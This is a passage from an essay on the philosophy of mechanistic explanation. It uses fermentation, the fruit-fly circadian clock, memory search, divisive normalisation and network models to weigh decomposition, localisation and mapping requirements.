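Taking a system apart helps only if its parts behave much the same on their own as they do together. Herbert Simon, an American economist and psychologist, argued in the 1960s that many complex systems come close to this. He called them *nearly decomposable*, meaning that interactions are stronger within components than between them, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

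Simon's example was a building whose outer walls let no heat through. The walls between its rooms let a little through, and the thin partitions dividing each room into cubicles let a lot through. Suppose there are two rooms with two cubicles each. Temperature differences within a room shrink with a time constant of 1 hour, and the difference between the rooms shrinks with a time constant of 100 hours.

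| Cubicle | At the start | After 5 hours | After 3 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room A, first | 30.0° | 24.7° | 18.0° |
| Room A, second | 20.0° | 24.6° | 18.0° |
| Room B, first | 14.0° | 11.4° | 18.0° |
| Room B, second | 8.0° | 11.3° | 18.0° |

During the first few hours, you can predict what happens in room A while ignoring room B. After that, you can treat each room as one object with one temperature and ignore its cubicles. Biologists use the same two simplifications when they study an enzyme in a test tube and then describe the cell in terms of what each enzyme does. Neither simplification would work if the walls were as thin as the partitions.

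### Buchner's yeast juice

Yeast turns sugar into alcohol and carbon dioxide. Louis Pasteur had argued that this fermentation was inseparable from the life of the yeast cell, and most biologists of the late nineteenth century agreed. In 1897 the German chemist Eduard Buchner ground up yeast with sand, pressed out the juice, and added sugar to preserve it. The juice contained no living cells, but it began to bubble and produce alcohol. Buchner attributed the whole process to one enzyme, which he called zymase.

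This was a reasonable guess, because the enzymes chemists knew each carried out a single reaction, such as splitting cane sugar in two. The overall equation for fermentation also looks like a single reaction, in which one molecule of glucose becomes two of alcohol and two of carbon dioxide. But "zymase" was only a name for whatever in the juice ferments sugar. Buchner had attributed fermentation to an enzyme instead of the whole cell, but the enzyme was still a black box because he hadn't explained how it turns sugar into alcohol.

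Bechtel and Abrahamsen, in *Thinking Dynamically About Biological Mechanisms*, recall that the 1993 book describes how scientists commonly move beyond such mistakes. They often begin with a *direct localisation*, which attributes the whole phenomenon to one component. They then move to a *complex localisation*, in which different parts perform a sequence of operations. Sometimes they find that even this is too simple, because the parts form cycles or other arrangements in an *integrated system*.

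Fermentation research followed this path. In the first decade of the twentieth century, the British chemists Arthur Harden and William Young pressed yeast juice through a gelatin filter. Neither the liquid that came through nor the residue could ferment sugar alone, but the two together could, so fermentation required at least two components. Phosphate does not appear in the overall equation for fermentation, but Harden and Young also found that adding it produced a burst of fermentation and that it ended up attached to sugar.

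Biochemists found many of the other steps by interfering with the process. If a poison blocks one reaction in a chain, the substance that reaction normally uses up accumulates. Different poisons caused different substances to accumulate, which revealed the intermediate steps and their order. By about 1940, the known chain had twelve reactions, each with its own enzyme.

But a linear sequence of twelve reactions still did not explain why yeast juice ferments much more slowly than living yeast. The early reactions use up two molecules of ATP, the cell's energy carrier, for each molecule of glucose, and later ones make four from a related substance called ADP. Living yeast uses the extra ATP for other things, which turns it back into ADP. Yeast juice uses little of the extra ATP, so ADP runs short and sugar with phosphate attached accumulates, as Harden and Young had seen. In 1945 the biochemist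 Otto Meyerhof made yeast juice ferment faster by adding an enzyme that breaks ATP down. The speed of an early step therefore depends on what happens to a product of a later one, which makes fermentation an integrated system in Bechtel and Richardson's sense.

### The clock as a black box

Fruit flies tend to emerge from their pupal cases in the morning, when the air is cool and damp. Flies kept in constant darkness as pupae still emerge in daily waves. A rhythm is *circadian* if it continues without outside cues and has a period of about a day that changes little with temperature.

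Bechtel and Richardson describe developing an explanation as a series of choice-points. An early one is whether the system produces the phenomenon or merely responds to its surroundings. This was difficult to settle for daily rhythms, because an animal in the dark might be sensing a faint daily signal that experimenters had not removed. Konopka (1972), in *Circadian Clock Mutants of Drosophila melanogaster*, gives the main reason for thinking that the rhythm comes from inside the animal. In constant conditions, the rhythm's period differs from 24 hours by a few minutes to more than an hour, and often differs between individuals. A shared external signal should keep them all at the same period.

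Researchers could study this internal clock through its stimulus-response relation. They kept animals in constant darkness, gave each group one pulse of light at a different point in its cycle, and measured how far the pulse shifted the later rhythm. A plot of the shift against the time of the pulse is a *phase-response curve*. Colin Pittendrigh and Victor Bruce made the first such curve for an insect, a species of fruit fly. Typically, a pulse early in the animal's night delays the rhythm, one late in the night advances it, and one during its day has little effect.

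The curve explains how an animal stays synchronized with the sun. A clock with a 25-hour cycle has to gain an hour every day, so the animal settles into a pattern in which light falls at the point in the cycle where the curve shows a one-hour advance. According to *Common features in diverse insect clocks*, such curves proved that the animal contains an oscillator with a period of roughly a day.

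They did not indicate what the oscillator was made of. Heavy water and drugs that block protein synthesis changed the clock, but Konopka writes that these experiments led to no new insight into how it worked. Only one model described the clock in fairly specific molecular terms, and nobody knew how to test it. *Time measurement in insect photoperiodism*, whose author entered the field in the 1950s, reports that some scientists considered biological rhythms close to the occult.

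### Three mutant flies

Konopka, a student of the geneticist Seymour Benzer, treated male flies with a chemical that causes mutations, bred about 2,000 separate lines from them, and looked for lines whose males emerged as often by night as by day. In *Clock Mutants of Drosophila melanogaster* (1971), Konopka and Benzer reported three such mutants, one with no rhythm, one with a period of about 19 hours, and one with a period of about 28 hours.

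Each fly emerges only once, so a population could lack a rhythm even if every fly had a working clock, because the clocks might be out of sync. To rule this out, the researchers used infrared light to record the movements of single flies, and found that flies from the arrhythmic line moved about at random times. The short and long periods also appeared in movement, so the same clock seems to control both emergence and activity, or at least the two depend on a shared component.

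All three mutations lay close together on the X chromosome. To find out whether they affected the same gene, Konopka and Benzer bred females with a different mutation on each X chromosome.

| Version on one chromosome | Version on the other | Period of activity |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | 24.4 hours |
| Short | Short | 19.5 hours |
| Short | Normal | 21.9 hours |
| Short | Arrhythmic | 19.5 hours |
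| Long | Long | 28.6 hours |
| Long | Normal | 25.5 hours |
| Long | Arrhythmic | 30.6 hours |
| Short | Long | 22.9 hours |

If the short and arrhythmic mutations were in different genes, a fly with one of each would still have a normal copy of each gene, and its period should be about 22 hours, like that of a fly with one short and one normal copy. The measured period was 19.5 hours, as if the arrhythmic chromosome contributed nothing. Konopka and Benzer suggested that the arrhythmic mutation disables the gene, while the other two alter its product. They named the gene *period*.

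Konopka also used the mutation to find out where in the body the clock is. He bred flies that were a patchwork of male and female tissue, in which the male parts had only the short version of the gene and the female parts also had a normal copy. Of 17 flies with entirely male heads, 14 had the 19-hour rhythm of a male mutant, whatever the sex of their body tissue, and the other three had no rhythm. Of eight with entirely female heads, five had a 22-hour rhythm and three had none. Some flies with mixed heads seemed to show both rhythms at once, as if each side of the head had its own clock. Konopka pointed out that the gene might act in one place and affect a clock somewhere else, so he had localised one component but possibly not the clock itself.

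Takahashi (2021), in *The 50th anniversary of the Konopka and Benzer 1971 paper in PNAS*, considers the 1971 paper the most important discovery leading to today's molecular understanding of animal clocks. But it would have been a mistake to conclude that the gene *period* is the clock, as Buchner had concluded that zymase ferments sugar. A mutation in a gene could change the clock's period in many ways, and there is no obvious reason why one molecule that does one thing would rise and fall every 24 hours.

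### Putting the loop together

In the 1980s geneticists isolated the *period* gene and could measure its products. A cell copies the gene into messenger RNA in its nucleus. The RNA then moves out of the nucleus, where the cell uses it to make a protein, PER. In 1990 Paul Hardin, Jeffrey Hall and Michael Rosbash showed that the amounts of messenger RNA and PER rise and fall daily, with PER peaking about eight hours after the RNA. In Konopka's mutants these molecular rhythms were shortened, lengthened or missing, like the rhythms of behaviour.

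PER also appeared in the nucleus, where the gene is. Hardin, Hall and Rosbash therefore proposed a feedback loop. The cell makes PER, some of it enters the nucleus, and there it somehow shuts down its own gene. With the gene off, the existing PER gradually breaks down, the gene comes back on, and the cycle repeats.

Bechtel uses *recomposition* to mean working out how the parts fit together and whether they would then produce the phenomenon. Bechtel and Abrahamsen explain in *Decomposing, Recomposing, and Situating Circadian Mechanisms* that this is often harder than decomposition, because a change in one part of a loop eventually affects that part again. They also object that Machamer and colleagues' definition of a mechanism, which includes a starting point and an end point, encourages people to look for chains, when a circadian clock is a loop with no first step.

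A person can run through the proposed loop in their head and see PER rise, fall and rise again, but can't tell this way whether the swings will continue or shrink until the amounts of messenger RNA and protein settle at constant levels. A description of the loop in words fits both outcomes, so deciding between them requires mathematics.

The biologist Brian Goodwin had already written down equations for a loop of this kind in 1965, with no particular clock in mind. In a simplified form, X is the amount of messenger, Y the amount of protein and Z the amount of the substance that represses the gene:

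dX/dt = a / (1 + Zⁿ) − kX

dY/dt = bX − kY

dZ/dt = cY − kZ

In each equation the first term is production and the second is breakdown, which here has the same rate k in all three. The exponent n is a Hill coefficient, as in the oxygen curve of haemoglobin, and determines how sharply production falls as the repressor increases. The next table shows what happens after a small disturbance. The loop's sensitivity is the percentage by which production of the messenger falls when the repressor increases by 1 per cent.

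| Sensitivity | Size of each swing compared with the one before |
|---|---|
| 2 | 12% |
| 4 | 39% |
| 8 | 100% |
| 10 | 130%, until the swings reach a fixed size |

With a sensitivity of 8, each of the three stages delays the wave of rising and falling amounts by a sixth of a cycle. These delays add up to half a cycle, and repression supplies the other half by turning a rise into a fall. But a stage that delays a wave by a sixth of a cycle also halves its size. The three stages together reduce the wave to an eighth of its size, so repression has to multiply the change by eight to restore it.

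In these equations the sensitivity is always smaller than n, so the loop keeps oscillating only if n is greater than 8. Goodwin had concluded from simulations on an early computer that an n of 2 or 3 would be enough. In 1968 J. S. Griffith found that n had to be about nine or more, which would require about nine repressor molecules to act together on one gene. Biologists considered this unrealistic. So a feedback loop can oscillate indefinitely, but it does not always do so.

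In 1995 Albert Goldbeter adapted Goodwin's model to the fly. He used five equations, which included the chemical changes that PER undergoes before it enters the nucleus. The first equation gives the change in the amount of messenger, M:

dM/dt = vₛ × Kⁿ / (Kⁿ + Pⁿ) − vₘ × M / (Kₘ + M)

P is the amount of PER in the nucleus, and K is the amount of nuclear PER that halves production. The maximum rates of production and breakdown are vₛ and vₘ. The last term differs from Goodwin's because the cell can break down only so much messenger at a time. Kₘ is the amount of messenger at which breakdown reaches half its maximum rate. Extra stages and limits of this kind make it easier for a loop to oscillate with a realistic n.

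Goldbeter's model settled at a steady level for some values of the rates, but for others that he considered biologically plausible, it produced a lasting 24-hour rhythm and returned to it after a disturbance. Changing only the maximum rate at which PER breaks down outside the nucleus could vary the period between 19.3 and 64 hours, which suggested how a mutation in one gene might speed up or slow down the clock.

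Bechtel and Abrahamsen call this combination of laboratory decomposition and mathematical recomposition *dynamic mechanistic explanation*. Each term in Goldbeter's equation corresponds to what a particular part does, which was not true of Hodgkin and Huxley's 1952 equations for n, m and h. But his model showed only that such a loop could keep a fly's time. PER turned out to lack the part needed to bind DNA, so it could not repress the gene directly. Over the next ten years, researchers found that PER enters the nucleus with another protein, TIM, and that the pair interferes with two other proteins, CLOCK and CYCLE, which switch on the *period* gene. Goldbeter's model had produced the right rhythm even though many parts were missing, so a successful recomposition does not prove that the list of parts is complete.

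Mammals have a similar loop, and researchers used what they knew about each loop to look for parts in the other. In the fly, for example, a protein called CRY helps light reset the clock. Mammals also have a version of CRY, but theirs replaces TIM as PER's partner. Researchers therefore looked for another protein that could do the job CRY does in flies, and found melanopsin.

### When a system will not come apart

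In mammals the central clock is in the suprachiasmatic nucleus, a pair of small clusters of nerve cells above where the optic nerves cross. In a mouse, each cluster has about 10,000 cells. Biologists at first assumed all the cells kept the same time in the same way. In 1995 David Welsh and colleagues separated the cells in a dish and found that their periods ranged from 21.25 to 26.25 hours, although an intact mouse runs in its wheel on a very regular schedule. Later work suggested that only about 30 per cent of the cells can sustain a rhythm on their own.

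The cells synchronize each other, mainly through a signalling molecule called VIP. Didier Gonze and colleagues simulated 1,000 Goodwin loops, each releasing VIP and responding to its average level. The simulated cells drifted out of sync when they didn't respond to VIP, and synchronized when their response was strong enough. A biologist who studied only separated cells would have found the loop but misjudged how well a cell keeps time. In *Mechanists Must be Holists Too*, Bechtel uses this case to argue that research on parts must be combined with research on the systems they belong to.

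Decomposition works best when a few operations produce the phenomenon and each depends mostly on what is inside the part that performs it. Bechtel and Richardson treat this as a matter of degree. As the influence of other parts grows, a system changes from nearly decomposable to *minimally decomposable*, and a part's operation becomes hard to identify without the rest of the system in place. At the extreme, the parts may all do much the same simple thing, so no part performs a recognisable share of the task. Localisation then fails, and the organisation of the parts explains nearly everything. Bechtel and Richardson's example is the *connectionist network*, an early kind of artificial neural network.

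The doctoral thesis *Decomposing complexity* examines a worry it finds in Bechtel and Richardson's book, that biochemical pathways lack the modular structure that decomposition assumes. Other critics think this assumption often fails for the brain. Silberstein and Chemero argue in *Constraints on localization and decomposition as explanatory strategies in the biological sciences* that systems neuroscience contains good explanations that use neither decomposition nor localisation. They conclude that philosophers must either stretch the idea of mechanistic explanation or accept that it has counterexamples. In later work that Hochstein quotes, Silberstein adds that stretching the idea could make it trivial, because any account of a complicated system would then count as mechanistic.

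The clock shows that a system can resist decomposition at one stage and still have a mechanistic explanation. Biologists misjudged the clock's regularity when they studied separated cells, but the models that corrected the mistake describe identified cells that release an identified molecule. This answer to Silberstein and Chemero doesn't work if nobody can say what a model's variables stand for, and their challenge is strongest in such cases.

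### Is the explanation the mechanism or the model?

Craver and Bechtel largely agree about which experiments reveal a mechanism, such as changing a part to see what happens to the whole, but they disagree about what an explanation is. Craver's *ontic* view is that the explanation of a fly's daily rhythm is the feedback loop in its cells. Bechtel's *epistemic* view is that the explanation is a representation of that loop, such as a diagram or a set of equations, that somebody uses to understand the rhythm.

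People do talk in Craver's way. They say that a cut brake line explains a car crash, and they mean the brake line itself, which would explain the crash even if nobody described it. His best argument is that the mechanism determines whether a representation is good. For example, Watson's proposal about holes in RNA made sense to people but was false. If an explanation were whatever gives people a sense of understanding, it would be hard to say what was wrong with Watson's proposal.

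Bechtel replies that "mechanisms do not explain themselves". The clock was running in flies long before 1971, but its existence alone did not give anyone an explanation. Explanations can also be wrong, as Buchner's was, and a wrong explanation can't be identical to a mechanism that doesn't exist. For Bechtel and Abrahamsen, explaining means using a representation, and they think philosophers should study how scientists do this.

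Bechtel and Abrahamsen cite the psychologist Mary Hegarty, who recorded people's eye movements and response times while they worked out how a set of pulleys would move. The pulleys all move at once, but people worked through them one by one in causal order and found it much harder to reason backwards. Bechtel and Abrahamsen argue that biologists similarly animate diagrams in their heads, and that they need equations and computers when too many things happen at once in a mechanism. This explains why a loop that seemed obvious on paper needed Goldbeter's model.

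This is partly a dispute about the word "explanation", which can mean either what accounts for an event or what a teacher gives to a class. Povich, in *Mechanistic Explanation in Psychology*, reports a rough consensus that a mechanistic explanation describes, represents or gives information about a mechanism, which fits Bechtel's use of the word better. But Bechtel accepts Craver's main point. He and Abrahamsen write that a correct model accurately describes relevant aspects of the mechanism, so they do not think a feeling of understanding is enough.

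The difference matters when people decide how to improve a model. Researchers after 1995 added newly discovered genes and proteins to Goldbeter's equations. For Craver, a model that captures more of the relevant parts explains more, although a smaller one may be more convenient. For Bechtel, convenience is part of what makes a representation explain, because somebody has to be able to reason with it. Suppose a computer could simulate every molecule in a clock cell and predict its rhythm perfectly, but nobody could tell which molecules mattered. Bechtel would say that nobody had explained the rhythm yet, while Craver could say that the explanation was already in the cell and the simulation had failed to pick out the relevant parts.

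## Can a system be explained while the box stays closed?

Craver and Bechtel disagree about what an explanation is, but both think that explaining how a system works requires describing its working parts. Many psychologists don't describe parts. They explain how people remember or recognise things by breaking the capacity into steps, and usually they can't say which cells carry them out. Are their explanations unfinished, or do they show that one can explain a system without knowing its parts?

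### Searching a remembered list

The American philosopher Robert Cummins described this kind of explanation in 1975. A *functional analysis* breaks a capacity into simpler capacities without saying which parts carry them out. One of his examples is an assembly line, where a factory makes a product by doing a simple task at each station in a set order. Cummins thought an analysis explains more when the component capacities are much less sophisticated than the original capacity and different in kind from it, and when their organisation is complex. Splitting the ability to remember six digits into two abilities to remember three would explain very little.

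In the 1960s, the psychologist Saul Sternberg showed people a short list of digits, then a test digit, and asked them to answer as fast as they could whether it had been on the list. The task has four steps: take in the test digit, compare it with the remembered ones, decide whether any matched, and respond. Answers took about 397 milliseconds plus 38 milliseconds for each digit on the list, as if people compared the digits one at a time.

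Someone who stops at the first match will get, on average, about halfway through the list, so "yes" answers should slow down only half as much as "no" answers as lists get longer. The table compares this with a search that always runs to the end, at 38 milliseconds per comparison.

| Digits on the list | "No", or "yes" if the search runs to the end | "Yes" if the search stops at a match |
|---|---|---|
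| 2 | 473 ms | 454 ms |
| 4 | 549 ms | 492 ms |
| 6 | 625 ms | 530 ms |

Sternberg found that both answers slowed down equally, and concluded that people go through the whole list even after they have found the digit.

This conclusion describes what happens between the test digit and the answer, so it goes beyond the stimulus-response relation and can be wrong. In the early 1970s the psychologist James Townsend showed that comparisons running at the same time can produce the same response times if each one slows down as the list gets longer. Sternberg's data therefore have the same identifiability problem as the two filters in series.

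### The sketch thesis

In 2011 Gualtiero Piccinini and Craver argued that a functional analysis is a mechanism sketch. Piccinini's *Functional Analyses as Mechanism Sketches* calls functional analyses "elliptical mechanistic explanations". On this view, Sternberg's four steps leave out which cells hold the digits and which compare them. If neuroscientists filled in these details, the analysis would become a full mechanistic explanation.

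Piccinini and Craver's main reason is that a step and the thing that carries it out depend on each other. A comparison requires something that does the comparing, and what a thing is made of limits what it can do. They conclude that psychology is not autonomous from neuroscience, because psychologists describe aspects of the same mechanisms. Barberis points out that this conclusion depends on a separate claim, that functional analysis and mechanistic explanation are not distinct kinds of explanation. Another critic objects in *Psychology and Neuroscience. The Distinctness Question* that Piccinini and Craver's reasons concern what functional analyses *should* be, whereas their argument needs a premise about what functional analyses are.

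Rumana (2025), in *Revisiting the Mechanism Sketch Argument*, defends the thesis for only some questions. A full account of why one person pressed "yes" at one moment would have to include her neurons, since they made a difference to what she did. But "yes" and "no" answers slow down equally, rather than at different rates, because people search the whole list, and naming the neurons would not improve that explanation.

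Rumana also thinks that a functional analysis includes the task, which a mechanism lacks. Whether "yes" is the correct answer depends on the list the experimenter showed, not on anything in the person's head. If tasks exist independently of the mechanisms that perform them, functional analysis is a distinct kind of explanation.

### Mapping a model onto a mechanism

In *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, Kaplan and Craver (2011) extended the argument to mathematical models. Their *model-to-mechanism-mapping* requirement is that the variables in an explanatory model must correspond to components, activities or organisational features of the mechanism, and the dependencies between the variables must correspond to causal relations between the components. Goldbeter's clock equations meet this requirement because M stands for the amount of a particular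 messenger RNA and changes with the amount of a particular protein.

A model of finger movements illustrates what they want to exclude. Point both index fingers forward and swing them from side to side in time with a metronome, both to the left and then both to the right. As the metronome speeds up, you will involuntarily switch to moving them in mirror image, both inwards and then both outwards. Hermann Haken, Scott Kelso and Herbert Bunz published an equation for this in 1985, which Povich gives as:

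dφ/dt = −a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ

Here φ measures how far the fingers are out of step. It is 0 for mirror-image movement and π (half a cycle) for movement in the same direction. When φ exceeds π by a small amount ε, the equation becomes approximately dε/dt = (a − 4b)ε. The deviation shrinks if b/a is above 1/4 and grows if it is below. Since b/a falls as the fingers speed up, same-direction movement becomes unstable at some speed, and only mirror-image movement remains stable.

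The equation predicts the switch, but neither a nor b refers to anything in the brain, the nerves or the muscles. Kaplan and Craver hold that the equation redescribes the phenomenon very precisely but doesn't explain it.

### Weiskopf's cognitive models

The philosopher Daniel Weiskopf rejects the requirement. Weiskopf (2011), in *Models and mechanisms in psychological explanation*, argues that models of how people recognise and categorise objects can be good explanations even if their elements do not correspond to parts of the brain. One of his examples is ALCOVE, a model in which a person files a new object under the category whose remembered examples it most resembles. For objects that vary in size and colour, the similarity to a remembered example is

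similarity = e^(−c × (attention to size × difference in size + attention to colour × difference in colour))

The constant c determines how quickly similarity falls with difference. Suppose c is 2 and someone remembers a large red object from category A and a small blue one from category B. She now sees a large blue object. If she divides her attention equally (0.5 each), its similarity to each example is e⁻¹, or 0.37, and she can't decide. If experience has taught her that only size matters, its similarity to the red object is 1 and to the blue one is e⁻², or 0.14, so she chooses A.

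An attention weight in a model of how people sort objects may depend on activity spread across much of the brain, with no single part corresponding to it. Yet researchers can use the model to answer what-if questions, such as how people would sort the same objects after training in which only colour mattered. Craver himself uses such questions to distinguish explanations from mere descriptions. In *Explanatory autonomy of cognitive models* (2017), Weiskopf adds that psychologists and neuroscientists build their models from different basic concepts and test them with different experiments. He grants in *Modeling and the autonomy of psychology* that this leaves open how far a psychological model and a neural one may disagree about what causes what.

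Povich replies in *Mechanisms and Model-Based Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging* that ALCOVE and Weiskopf's other examples are mechanism sketches. He appeals to a method in which researchers fit a cognitive model to a person's answers, calculate the value of one of its internal variables on every trial, and look for brain regions whose activity rises and falls with that value. Researchers have found such regions for some variables in categorisation models.

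These findings make it more plausible that the variables describe something real. But activity that changes with a variable may come from a region that only responds to the computation, just as the vesicles at the end of an axon respond to the nerve impulse. The findings also don't show that the models explained nothing before the brain scans.

### One formula and many circuits

Neuroscientists sometimes leave out a system's parts on purpose. *Minimal models and canonical neural computations* (Chirimuuta 2013) bases its case against Kaplan on a formula for cells in the visual cortex. Around 1960, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel discovered that some cells in a cat's visual cortex respond strongly to a bar of light at a particular place and angle. They thought each cell simply added up signals from an earlier relay station. But if an experimenter lays a horizontal bar over a vertical one, a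 cell tuned to vertical bars responds less, even though its input is unchanged on their account.

In 1992 David Heeger proposed that each cell's response is its own drive divided by the activity of the cells around it:

response of cell i = Eᵢ / (σ² + ΣE)

Eᵢ is how strongly the stimulus drives cell i, ΣE is the total drive to all the cells in the neighbourhood, and σ² is a constant that determines how soon the response levels off. This calculation is called *divisive normalisation*. The table applies it to an invented neighbourhood of two cells, one that responds most to vertical bars and one that responds most to horizontal bars, with σ² = 2.

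| Stimulus | Drive (vertical cell, horizontal cell) | Response of vertical cell | Response of horizontal cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical bar | 8, 0 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Vertical and horizontal bars together | 8, 8 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Tilted bar, faint | 8, 2 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| The same tilted bar, ten times as strong | 80, 20 | 0.78 | 0.20 |

The second row reproduces the puzzling drop. In the last two rows, a much stronger stimulus hardly changes the responses, and the vertical cell still responds four times as strongly as the horizontal one. An advantage of the arrangement is therefore that the cells indicate the same angle at any contrast.

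Kaplan would expect researchers to improve such a model by adding parts, and in 1994 Heeger and Matteo Carandini tried to do so. They suggested that neighbouring cells open channels in a cell's membrane, letting its excitatory current leak away, much as chloride channels weaken excitation in the fly's T4 cells. If they were right, a drug that blocks inhibition should have abolished the effect of the second bar, but it did not.

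By 2012 researchers had fitted the same normalization formula to the retina, the auditory cortex, the sense of smell in invertebrates, and visual attention, and had evidence that different circuits perform the division differently. Carandini and Heeger called normalization a *canonical neural computation*, a standard operation that the brain uses in many places. They thought it was common because of what it computes, not because these systems share a mechanism.

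According to Chirimuuta, so many circuits compute normalisation because it makes signals efficient. Neighbouring points in a natural scene tend to look alike, so neighbouring cells tend to repeat one another's information. Normalisation divides each cell's response by the activity around it, which removes some of the repetition. In 2001 Odelia Schwartz and Eero Simoncelli showed in simulations that normalisation makes the responses of model cells for vision and hearing more independent. Chirimuuta argues that adding biophysical detail would make this explanation worse, because the efficiency is the same in circuits whose details differ.

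Chirimuuta seems right about the question she asks, but Kaplan asks a different one. Explaining why the visual cortex normalises doesn't explain how a cell in a cat's cortex carries out the division. In Salmon's terms, Kaplan wants a constitutive explanation, and hers is closer to an etiological one. Siegel and Craver, in *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations*, class an account of how the kidney evolved as etiological. Efficient coding belongs in the same class, as Chirimuuta partly accepts when she compares it to explanations from natural selection. It also depends on some process, such as selection or learning, having favoured efficient circuits, and she leaves it to others to specify that process. Her example refutes Kaplan's claim that all explanatory models in computational neuroscience are mechanistic, but it doesn't refute his requirement for models that explain how a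 particular circuit works.

The philosopher Lauren Ross raises a different difficulty in *Dynamical Models and Explanation* (2015). Some nerve cells with quite different sets of ion channels all start to fire very slowly when the current they receive just exceeds a threshold, then speed up smoothly as the current rises. Mathematicians have shown that, near the threshold, the detailed equations for all such cells reduce to one simple equation. In it, the firing rate grows with the square root of the excess current, so quadrupling the excess doubles the rate. The reduction shows why the differences between the channels don't matter, which no description of one cell's channels could show.

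### Explaining by the pattern of connections

Some explanations describe a system's parts almost entirely by how they connect. Bassett and Bertolero (2019), in *On the nature of explanations offered by network science*, treat the brain as a network of nodes (usually regions) and edges (connections between them). Regions that connect mostly with one another form a *module*. A region whose connections spread evenly over many modules is a *connector hub*.

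To measure how widely a region's connections are spread across modules, researchers square the share that goes to each module and subtract the sum of the squares from 1. A region whose twelve connections all go to one module scores 0. If the twelve are split evenly among four modules, it scores 1 − 4 × 0.25², or 0.75.

Bassett and Bertolero use such scores to support the idea that hubs pass information between modules, which lets each module do its own work. People with strong connector hubs tend to have more clearly separated modules and do better on cognitive tests, while damage to hubs makes the modules less distinct and causes widespread deficits. They consider this explanation mechanistic because a mechanism's parts can be any size. They also warn against confusing necessity with causation. A dirt bike's rear wheel stops if the chain breaks, for example, but the chain does not generate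 the force.

One weakness is that in many studies an edge stands only for a correlation between the activity of two regions, rather than for a bundle of nerve fibres. Two regions that both respond to a third will be correlated even if neither affects the other. A map of such correlations, whatever its shape, doesn't meet the second clause of Kaplan and Craver's requirement.

Arnon Levy and Bechtel's 2013 article on abstraction uses an example with causal connections, the small wiring patterns that recur in the networks by which genes control one another. In one pattern, the *feed-forward loop*, protein X switches on the gene for protein Y, and a third gene, Z, switches on only when both X and Y are present.

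Suppose that once X appears, Y builds up towards its full level with a time constant of 30 minutes, and that Z needs half that level. Z then starts 0.69 × 30, or about 21 minutes, after X. If X disappears before then, Z never starts, and if X disappears later, Z stops at once. The loop therefore responds only to lasting signals. Biologists have measured such a delay in a bacterium's genes for digesting the sugar arabinose. The explanation includes three parts but not their chemistry, and it applies to any three genes with this wiring and suitable rates.

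### Quarter-neurons

Suppose the mechanists are right that an explanation has to describe parts. They still need a rule for choosing the parts, and Franklin-Hall (2016), in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, argues that they don't have one. Her example is a nerve cell's capacity to release a chemical signal at one end when it receives one at the other. The textbook explanation describes channels, charged particles and vesicles. She constructs three rivals that also describe organised parts and connect the input with the output:

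- When the signal arrives, the membrane vibrates slightly. The vibration has no further effect, but calcium always enters the far end of the cell afterwards, and then the cell releases its own signal.
- The cell consists of four large chunks, each a quarter of its length. The signal changes the first quarter, which changes the second, and so on until the last quarter releases the chemical.
- The cell consists of atoms, and the explanation follows every one of them.

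The vibration is the easiest to exclude. If you stopped the membrane from vibrating, the cell would still release its chemical, so by Woodward's test the vibration is not a cause. Franklin-Hall accepts this answer but notes that it comes from a general theory of causation, not from the idea of a mechanism. She shares the common complaint that "activities" are too poorly defined to exclude the vibration instead.

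The quarter-neurons are harder to exclude because they are real and meet the mutual manipulability criterion. Changing what happens in the third quarter of a neuron changes whether the cell releases its signal, and giving the cell an input changes what happens in that quarter. Quarter-neurons also pass Craver's other tests for a genuine part, since physiologists can detect them with several instruments, use them to change other things, and find them in healthy animals.

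Craver also requires a part to have a stable set of properties. Many proteins lose their structure outside a narrow range of acidity, so requiring the most stable parts would favour atoms over channels. Requiring only that a part keep the relevant properties for as long as the cell works doesn't exclude the quarters. Defining the right parts as those that physiologists accept would only describe what physiologists do.

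Mechanists think that describing a cell's channels explains more than treating the cell as a black box. They then have to say why describing the channels' atoms wouldn't explain even more, which Franklin-Hall calls the stop problem. Bechtel and Craver reply that one should explain each mechanism by the components one level below it, but this assumes that we can already tell components from arbitrary chunks.

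The quarter-neuron also creates a problem for the mapping requirement. It meets the requirement because its variables correspond to real pieces of the cell and its dependencies to real causal relations. Sternberg's analysis has trouble meeting it because it identifies no pieces. Yet we learn something surprising from Sternberg's analysis, and little from the quarter-neuron except that the signal travels along the cell.

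The quarter-neuron leaves most questions about what would happen if something changed unanswered. It gives no reason to expect that pufferfish poison would stop the cell, or that the cell would fail in a fluid without calcium. Judging an explanation by whether it answers such questions might also solve the stop problem, if following the atoms adds no answers to the questions a physiologist is asking. But then the explanation consists of the answers, and a description of parts is valuable because it usually supplies many of them.

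### Does abstraction save the thesis?

Several mechanists reply that they never asked for all the details. Levy and Bechtel regard the feed-forward loop as a mechanistic explanation, and a better one because it leaves out the chemistry. Levy had said the same of Hodgkin and Huxley's equations. Worth Boone and Piccinini argued in 2016 that abstraction is part of mechanistic explanation, because an account of a *type* of mechanism must omit whatever varies between its instances. In *Neural Computation, Multiple Realizability, and the Prospects for Mechanistic Explanation*, Kaplan denies that canonical computations need a separate kind of explanation, on the grounds that each normalising circuit still has a mechanism, even if no two are alike.

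This does save something, but it weakens the requirement. In 2011 Kaplan wrote that a more accurate and detailed model explains better, other things being equal. Siegel and Craver now say that, under the requirement, a model needs to include only *some* details of the mechanism and doesn't count as better for including more. The requirement still rules out the pupil's curve and the finger equation as explanations of how the body does these things. The feed-forward loop meets it, and could have been false, for instance if Z had not needed Y.

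But the weaker requirement no longer supports Piccinini and Craver's claim about psychology. If people really compare a test digit with every digit on the list, Sternberg's analysis gives some details of what happens inside them. If those details are enough, psychologists can meet the requirement without mentioning neurons. If they are not enough because he names no parts, mechanists have to explain why he must name the parts when they may leave out the parts' chemistry.

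A biologist can remove gene Y and leave X and Z in place, but nobody knows whether "comparing" and "deciding" are done by separate parts of the brain. This matters because response times could not rule out Townsend's parallel model, and intervening on separate parts might.

Some mechanists, however, define mechanisms too broadly to give this answer. Povich counts as a mechanism any collection of entities whose organised activity produces the behaviour, even if the entities lack neat boundaries or locations. He points out that this definition still excludes mere aggregates, such as the particles that make up the concentration of a fluid, which stays the same however one rearranges them. But hardly anyone in this dispute thinks that memory is an aggregate. Weiskopf's models also describe mechanisms under this definition, and he loses little by agreeing that they do.

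### Aspirin before and after 1971

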